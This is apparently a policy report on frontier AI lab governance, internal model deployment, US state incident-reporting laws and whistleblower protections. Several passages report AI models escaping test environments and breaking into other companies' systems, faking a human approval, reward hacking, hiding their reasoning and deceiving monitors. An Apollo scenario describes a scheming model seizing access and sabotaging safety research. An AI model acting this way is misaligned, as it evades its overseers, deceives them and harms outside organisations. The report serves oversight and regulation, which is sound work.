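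An empty board seat can also change who wins a vote. Loops described a board of seven in early October 2026, with four seats for the trust to fill, two for ordinary shareholders and one for investors. The trust had filled only three of its seats, so its directors held three of the six votes, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. He could therefore have defeated the trust's directors with the votes of his sister and fellow director, Daniela, and the investors' director. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's side would win by four votes to three. A regulator should ask how many seats are occupied as well as who has the right to fill them.

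Before the founders' share became public, critics worried more about investors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a Harvard law paper about the bodies that guard an AI company's mission. Public shareholders will have at most 49.9% of the vote, so they can no longer outvote the founders. This limit protects the mission from investors but not from the founders.

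### OpenAI's board in 2023 and since

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The directors had the legal power to remove him. They chose their own members, no shareholder could outvote them, and Altman had no controlling stake.

OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. Fan and Nguyen cover the investigation in a law review article on AI companies' governance.

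The board's legal power failed partly because the employees had a lot to lose. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. The directors also explained their decision too vaguely for the staff to judge whether it was justified. A board that wants to overrule a popular founder probably needs to show its evidence, at least to the people whose work the company depends on.

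Staff could also stop a reckless founder. If most of the engineers at SpaceX or Meta refused to work on a dangerous model, the founder's voting control wouldn't be enough to finish it. That protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering, and a founder can also dismiss the first few people who object.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they allowed the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, considers the most important one to be the rule that directors may weigh only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security.

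The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, which is a clearer answer to the fourth question than the other companies give. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally requested a delay. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company hadn't resisted. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

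Not For Private Gain's review in September 2026 also found weaknesses:

- Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors was therefore mostly a power that the same people held over themselves.
- The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Ten months after the restructuring it hadn't done so. Two new directors had joined both boards, and both ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI.
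- The committee's members were part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they had staff of their own.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain couldn't tell whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models. If nobody had, the committee wouldn't have known it had a reason to use its power to stop a release. The group also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers if the company sells shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

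### Labs that publish less

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and became its chief executive in 2025. The company has planned to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, so it would avoid until then the checks that begin when a product is released. Sutskever has stated a commitment to safety, but outsiders don't know whether anyone could overrule him, because the company hasn't published who holds its votes or who could remove him.

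Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, founded Thinking Machines Lab. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If that is still true, the board can't overrule her even when every other director disagrees. The company hasn't published its charter, so the exact terms and any exceptions are unknown.

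DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of the company in early 2025, according to Bloomberg. Chinese law generally lets shareholders with two-thirds of the votes change a company's articles, so that stake would be enough for control without special shares. The Chinese government probably has more power over DeepSeek than the company's records show, and it could act as a check on Liang, but only if it wanted to slow him down.

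| Company | Who elects most directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who could halt a release against the chief executive's wishes | Who can change these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk | No director or shareholder | Nobody without Musk's consent |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which he elects | No director he can't replace | Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
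| Anthropic | The trust | The board | The board, if the trust's directors agree | Founders with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading; trust agreement not public |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The board, which the Foundation appoints | The Foundation's safety committee | Partly the attorneys general, through their agreements |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
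| Thinking Machines | Not public | Probably nobody without Murati's consent | Probably nobody on the board | Not public |
| DeepSeek | Liang, if he still has his 2025 stake | Liang, on the same condition | No other shareholder; possibly the state | Liang, on the same condition |

### Founder control as protection from investors

A cautious founder with a majority of the votes can overrule investors who want speed. Investors may want too much speed because a delay costs them money now, while most of the harm it might prevent would fall on other people. Weinberg and Pau's sources gave this sort of reason for the extra votes at Anthropic, which were meant to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. The pressure for speed could be considerable, because Anthropic needs a great deal of revenue to pay for its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

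Anthropic soon provided a test. On 30 November 2026, five weeks after the company filed to go public, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

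This was more than Mowshowitz had expected from the company's own filing; a month earlier, he had concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It is some evidence that the company's leaders will accept a disadvantage that investors might dislike.

The six-week delay is weak evidence for founder control, though. The founders' share is created only at the public offering, which Anthropic was still preparing in November, so the leaders may have made the decision without it. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project also estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to fix specific security problems, but outsiders would need to see what it fixed.

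OpenAI is a useful comparison because its chief executive has no controlling vote. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and testing in the summer of 2026, when its Astra model approached the company's critical level for cyber capability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A company can therefore slow down without a controlling founder, and a controlling founder does not always want to slow down. RTÉ reports that capital spending on AI at Musk's combined company rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in 2025, when the company lost $4.9 billion. Some of his investors might well have preferred a slower pace.

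Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, critics attacked Anthropic's record in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want faster development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

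Signatures don't show whether the charge is true, and people with such different views may have signed for different reasons. The organisers' one argument that bears directly on founder control was that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The company's leaders were able to withdraw that promise, and they could end the November delay early in the same way. The delay came after the statement and answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't make future pauses binding. That would require someone outside the founders' control to have the power to enforce them.

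### Evidence from other dual-class companies

Many companies outside AI have controlling founders, and researchers have studied how their shareholders fare. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with one class of shares have trailed by 2.4 points.

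That is good news for investors who buy early, but it doesn't show that founder control caused the gains. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are eager to buy, so the strongest companies may be the most likely to have them. Three years is also a short period. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that dual-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than similar single-class companies and lose the advantage as they age.

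In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that companies with a wider gap between votes and ownership paid their chief executives more and made more acquisitions that lost shareholders money. This is probably because a founder who controls a company with 9.1% of its equity bears only about nine cents of every dollar it loses, so a pet project costs the founder little.

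These studies measure gains and losses to shareholders, so they are indirect evidence about safety. The share price could rise after a reckless release that endangers the public, or fall after a wise delay. The studies give a reason to doubt that founders with extra votes will generally use those votes to make patient, careful decisions, but they don't show how founders behave when a mistake could harm millions of people who own no shares.

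The Council of Institutional Investors wants extra votes to expire within seven years of a company going public, unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. SpaceX's extra votes have no time limit, and Anthropic's depend on how many founders remain. Seven years is a very long time in AI. Even when the votes do expire, control passes to ordinary shareholders, who may want the company to move faster.

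A more direct remedy would leave the founder in charge of the business but give someone else the power to halt a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee is the nearest existing example. The board committees that companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could do something similar, but only where the founder doesn't choose the directors. At SpaceX, Musk could replace a committee's members before they finished their review, much as Holmes could have replaced her board at Theranos.

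## Finding out what a lab runs internally

A regulator may know where a company's data centres are and who controls the company without knowing which models its staff are using. By late 2026 those models were stronger than any on sale.

### Why companies use their best models first

Part of the delay before release is ordinary testing. Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected companies to develop a stronger reason to hold models back, and so to keep more of them internal. They argued that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so a model that does some of their work could be worth more inside the company than on sale. It would help build the next model, which would help even more, and the leading company would pull further ahead. Selling the model would give rivals the same help, and they may also train their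 own models on its answers.

Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. Research probably sped up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Even a much smaller gain would be a large advantage to share with a competitor.

A developer may also keep a model internal because it is too dangerous to release. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in tests. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. The most advanced ones have also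 hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

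Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But public evidence supports what they said about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

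The companies were also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. That would prevent misuse by customers but not theft or misuse by staff, and the checks that begin at release would never start.

### How long the gap lasts

Nobody regularly publishes measurements of the time between a model's first internal use and its release. The evidence so far is Mythos's 42 days of internal use before a limited release, OpenAI's plan in 2025 to hold back a model for months, and the AI Futures Project's guess of three to nine months. That isn't enough to establish a trend, and Mills's sources didn't say how long the current gap is.

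The delay in weeks can also understate the gap in capability. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October, the company makes as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in twelve, so its public models would fall further behind its internal ones even if it released new models just as promptly. Its current pause on general releases also has no end date. The gap in capability has therefore probably grown since 2025, although the evidence for a longer delay is poor.

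### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues focused on two ways internal deployment could end badly. In one, a company unknowingly assigns its research to a "scheming" model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The model might replace some of the safety researchers. It would use the access that comes with the job to gain more access and computing power. Charnock and colleagues add that such a model could distort safety research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data.

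In the other scenario, which doesn't require a scheming model, a company's AI speeds up its own development so much that the company gains enormous economic and political power before outsiders notice. Elected governments could then lose their ability to constrain the company, gradually or all at once.

These were predictions, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally. Some evidence now supports parts of the first scenario. An early version of Mythos faked a human approval during internal use, and Mills's sources described models deceiving their monitors. Neither case shows a lasting hidden goal. The second scenario is still speculative, though its starting point, internal progress that outsiders can't follow, looks much less so.

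The Apollo report proposes five safeguards, based partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides:

- Companies would test models for scheming before internal use and put controls in place to contain it.
- Written rules would limit which staff and which AI systems could use the strongest models, and for what.
- A technical team would monitor internal use, and an oversight board would supervise decisions about it.
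- Selected government agencies and cleared staff would get a system card describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards before internal deployment.
- Companies and governments would plan together for emergencies that got past the other measures.

With a lone developer, the first three would depend on people the owner can dismiss. The system card is the most useful of the five because it would inform someone outside the lab before the risk began. But Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies. They suggested that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for the information. That offer wouldn't tempt an owner who already had both.

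### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared American and European rules and found three weaknesses in how they handled internal deployment.

The rules are often unclear about when they apply to internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts and thought most could be read as including internal use in "deployment". The New York and Illinois laws can't be read that way, because they define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. They cover internal use in separate clauses, one of which requires a developer to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively".

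Assessments also go out of date. A company has to settle on a version of a model to sell it, but it can keep retraining an internal model, connecting it to other systems and giving it new permissions. An assessment from January might describe a quite different model from the one staff are using in March.

The third weakness is that regulators can't find out on their own which internal models exist. They need information to decide where to use their powers, but often they can get it only by using those powers. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which have to submit their plans before a trial begins.

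### What three states require

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 came first, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) summarises what it requires. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July with a law that Anthropic and OpenAI supported, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

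| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027; safety framework from 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Internal use (large developers only) | Published safety framework; confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
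| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Who gets the ordinary incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

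The New York fines are the amounts the governor's office announced. The bill originally allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. New York's law exempts universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

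A safety framework is a public document in which a large developer explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a model. This duty doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company, so the public would see the company's general approach but nothing about that model.

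The confidential summaries give the state more information. They must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so they will contain very little if a company does very little assessment. All three states exempt the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. New York will publish anonymised information about incidents from 2028, and Illinois from 2029.

The $500 million revenue threshold could exempt a lone developer from some disclosure requirements. If Safe Superintelligence, which has no plans to sell anything soon, trained a model above the computation threshold with little or no revenue, it would have to report critical incidents but wouldn't have to provide a framework or a quarterly summary. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, even the fine for failing to report an incident applies only to large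 developers. A company can't stay below the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a separate firm under the same owner, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models, which the revenue threshold leaves out, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might need more legislation. An easy fix would be to drop the revenue threshold for internal-use reports. Training a model above the computation threshold costs at least $120 million, so no developer that does it is a small business in any ordinary sense.

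New York and Illinois also improve on California by making large developers register with the state. In Illinois, private companies must list everyone who owns at least 5%, but public companies must list only owners of at least 50%. Elon Musk holds about 46% of SpaceX's shares and 82.3% of its votes, so he might be listed only if Illinois counts votes rather than shares. Illinois should count votes if the register is meant to identify who controls a developer.

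John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than they can write detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. If governments act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. That aim is sensible, but achieving it depends on requiring companies to report the events that matter.

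### The 2026 testing incidents

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. AI agents it was testing had bypassed its internal controls and reached the open internet. Meta disclosed an incident in early August, and by then Anthropic had also reported one. Anthropic reported another in September. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

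All three companies told the public. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them also reported to California, because such reports are confidential. Merken and Scarcella add that outside researchers have identified further incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI's agents. If the researchers are right, the voluntary disclosures were incomplete.

California's was the only one of the three laws in force at the time. Its definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois adopted, has four parts:

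1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The laws define such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

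Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so only the fourth part could apply. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, but a model that escapes through a software flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. A company could also argue that the test was designed to provoke the behaviour, but this seems weak because a hacking test is meant to make a model hack its assigned target rather than mislead its developer. Even if that argument failed, the developer would still be the first to judge whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

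The New York and Illinois laws wouldn't have changed that conclusion. They would have cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but only for an incident that met the same definition. A quarterly summary might have mentioned the escapes if the company had treated its testing as internal use and assessed the risk.

Other American laws would have added little. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was private, and a testing incident would rarely matter to Meta's investors. State laws on data breaches apply if certain personal information is exposed. The White House accord of September asks companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways, but it creates no legal duty, and its internal reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

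The Mythos incident from earlier in the year fits the legal definition better than the break-in at another company. The model faked a keypress to approve an agent's requests during ordinary internal use, which is fairly clearly deception. Anthropic reported no harm to outsiders from the incident, and it could still have judged that catastrophic risk hadn't materially increased.

A better rule would make developers report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A wider duty would produce many minor reports, and the agency would need technical staff to sort them. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how to handle that sorting, and they think the state must do more to get enough information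 about serious incidents.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues drew up questions about a company's internal models under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They ask, for example, how long the models work without human direction, whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. They would give priority to four items:

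- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' abilities differ, in broad terms, from those of the public models;
- which safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

Answers to the second question would show outsiders roughly how large the gap is without revealing how to build the model. The answer to the fourth must be a number, which is harder to keep vague and easier to check later. State agencies could include all four questions in their forms for quarterly summaries if the laws let them prescribe the contents.

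Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The earlier trigger matters because a short gap can fall entirely between two scheduled reports. If internal use is equally likely to begin on any day of the 90-day cycle, a 42-day gap like that of Mythos has a 53% chance of being missed this way. A developer could still decide that a new model wasn't a significant change, so a law should always count the first internal use of a more capable model as one.

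### Help for thieves and rivals

A company's answers could help its competitors and anyone trying to get around its safeguards. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors would learn something about its strategy and might speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues propose delaying publication of some facts and separating public summaries from confidential detail.

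The state laws mostly follow this division. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and Illinois must restrict internal-use reports to officials who need them. Someone could still steal a confidential report from a state agency, but knowing that a model can break into a certain kind of software is far less useful to a thief than having the model itself.

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among rival companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It isn't clear how much they have shared, but the agreement makes it harder to argue that such information must never leave a company.

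### Reports with nothing in them

A more serious problem is that a company could file every report on time and still tell the state almost nothing. Kwon and Casper found no provision in either the California or the New York law for independently verifying the reports.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use against them. But regulators can use that record only if someone eventually discovers that a statement was false. The fine for a first false statement is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Damage to its reputation could cost a company much more, but an owner who sells nothing and has no outside investors would worry much less about that.

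Compulsory reporting could make a company examine its models less closely, since it can't report a problem it never looked for. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about publication, and confidential reports would reduce it. The law could also require specific tests, as well as specifying the results a company must hand over. Detailed tests go out of date quickly, so an agency would need the power to change them without a new law.

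Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Until then, a company's own staff are best placed to notice a false or empty report.

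## How insiders can report danger, and what protects them

An employee who discovers a false report, or a dangerous model that nobody outside the company has heard of, has to decide whether speaking up is worth what they could lose. At OpenAI in early 2024, that could be most of their family's savings.

### Kokotajlo and the OpenAI agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the AI Futures Project's essay against secret development, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Staff who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First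 Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Within about a week, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released most former employees from their promises. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat, but Vox found company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Kokotajlo needed a reporter and a willingness to lose the money in order to win, though he didn't need a court or a regulator.

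The next month he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
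- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI insiders had also complained to the SEC. They alleged that the company's contracts required staff to get permission before giving confidential information to federal regulators. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from obstructing reports to the agency, but it covers only reports of possible securities law violations.

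### Dangers that break no law

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, each usually for people who report a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud or unsafe aircraft. The 13 signatories pointed out that these laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine that, before OpenAI's testing incident of July 2026, an employee saw that the model could escape its test environment, thought this a serious danger to the public, and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the most important part of the main federal proposal is its protection for people who report danger, whether or not a law was broken.

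### One engineer, from the first doubt to dismissal

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers that run an unreleased model. She finds logs showing that the model has twice switched off the software that monitors it. Her managers plan to let it start training its successor the following week.

An insider would normally tell her manager or the safety team first, since they can act fastest and may know something she doesn't. If they dismiss her concern, she could go to the board, a state attorney general, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Going to a journalist is much riskier, because American laws for private-sector workers rarely protect disclosures to the press. She can talk to her own lawyer in confidence at any point, and should probably do so before contacting anyone outside the company.

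The law is less clear about what she can disclose. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may not be protected if the model's behaviour is dangerous but legal. She can reduce the risk by describing what happened and leaving out how the model works. An investigator needs the dates, the names of the logs and the names of the people who saw them, and can then demand the records from the company. Copying thousands of files would give the company a separate reason to dismiss or sue her.

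An insider usually doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. Under most of the relevant laws, the test is whether she reasonably believed it was, given what she knew. A dated note of what she saw, whom she told and how they answered would help show that her belief was reasonable. So would a second opinion, which is hard to get in a secretive company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Karl Koch founded, passes insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for confidential details.

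If the company dismisses her two weeks later, citing poor performance, she has to connect the dismissal to her report, which can be difficult even when the timing looks suspicious. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

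Some laws deal with this problem by dividing the burden of proof. The worker only has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Under such a rule, the engineer's dated notes and earlier performance reviews could decide the case.

### California's narrow protection

California's SB 53 uses that burden of proof, but the engineer might not qualify for its protection. The law protects employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of the safety team clearly meets that description, but someone who maintains computers may not. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* quotes a critic who notes that the law also leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. *California AI Law Created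 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that last-minute amendments narrowed who was eligible.

If the engineer does qualify, she can report on two grounds. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If she thinks the model could shut down one hospital and kill ten people, that harm is below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that evades its developer's control could well be dangerous enough, but she would need some reason to expect harm on that scale.

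The second way, reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, has no such threshold. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company promised in its framework to investigate any model that disables its monitoring before giving that model more responsibility, her managers' plan would break the law. A lawyer would probably start by comparing the company's conduct with its framework. Because vague promises are hard to break, the requirement also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

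Staff outside the protected group still have some protection, because an older California law covers almost any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager. So the engineer could safely report that the company had ignored its framework, but perhaps not that the model was dangerous.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and protected colleagues with the authority to investigate. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports and is the state agency best placed to compare them with an insider's account. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send whoever made a report a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A developer with little revenue doesn't have to provide the channel, but it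 still can't retaliate.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

If the engineer worked in New York, the state's general labour law would help her more than its new AI law. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or they expect the employer to destroy evidence.

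Since January 2025, Illinois has had a rule similar to New York's, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states. The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects an employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member.

These laws generally protect people who work in the state, while many frontier AI staff work in California. An engineer at xAI's data centres in Memphis would be less protected than either group, because Tennessee's statute covers workers only if they were dismissed solely for refusing to keep silent about illegal activities.

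The EU protects more people, but a report must concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues who help them. Our engineer's concern could still qualify, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and ignoring a model that disables its own monitoring looks like a failure to do so. A company could reply that these duties don't apply to a model it has never put on the market.

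The directive also allows a worker to go public if the authorities haven't acted properly on a report, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason.

The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Someone in California can use it as easily as someone in Dublin, but European law probably won't help a Californian who is fired for reporting get her job back.

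### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

This phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for more than three decades. In one case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers, including on a parkway where accidents had increased. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, without requiring proof that a catastrophe was coming. Chambers eventually won and returned to her post in 2011.

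Some warnings about frontier AI come much closer to meeting this test than others. "Superintelligence could kill everyone" describes a grave harm, but a court would ask when and how. The engineer can name a model, two incidents and a date the following week. Staff worried about slower problems, such as safety research falling behind, would find the test harder to meet.

### Three federal proposals

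Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress about a violation of federal law, a serious AI danger, or a security weakness that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. The bill sets no revenue or computation threshold, so it would also cover a company that sells nothing.

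The security clause addresses a complaint that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has already made. He has said that the company reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury trial if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. She couldn't sign these rights away, and the company couldn't force her into arbitration first.

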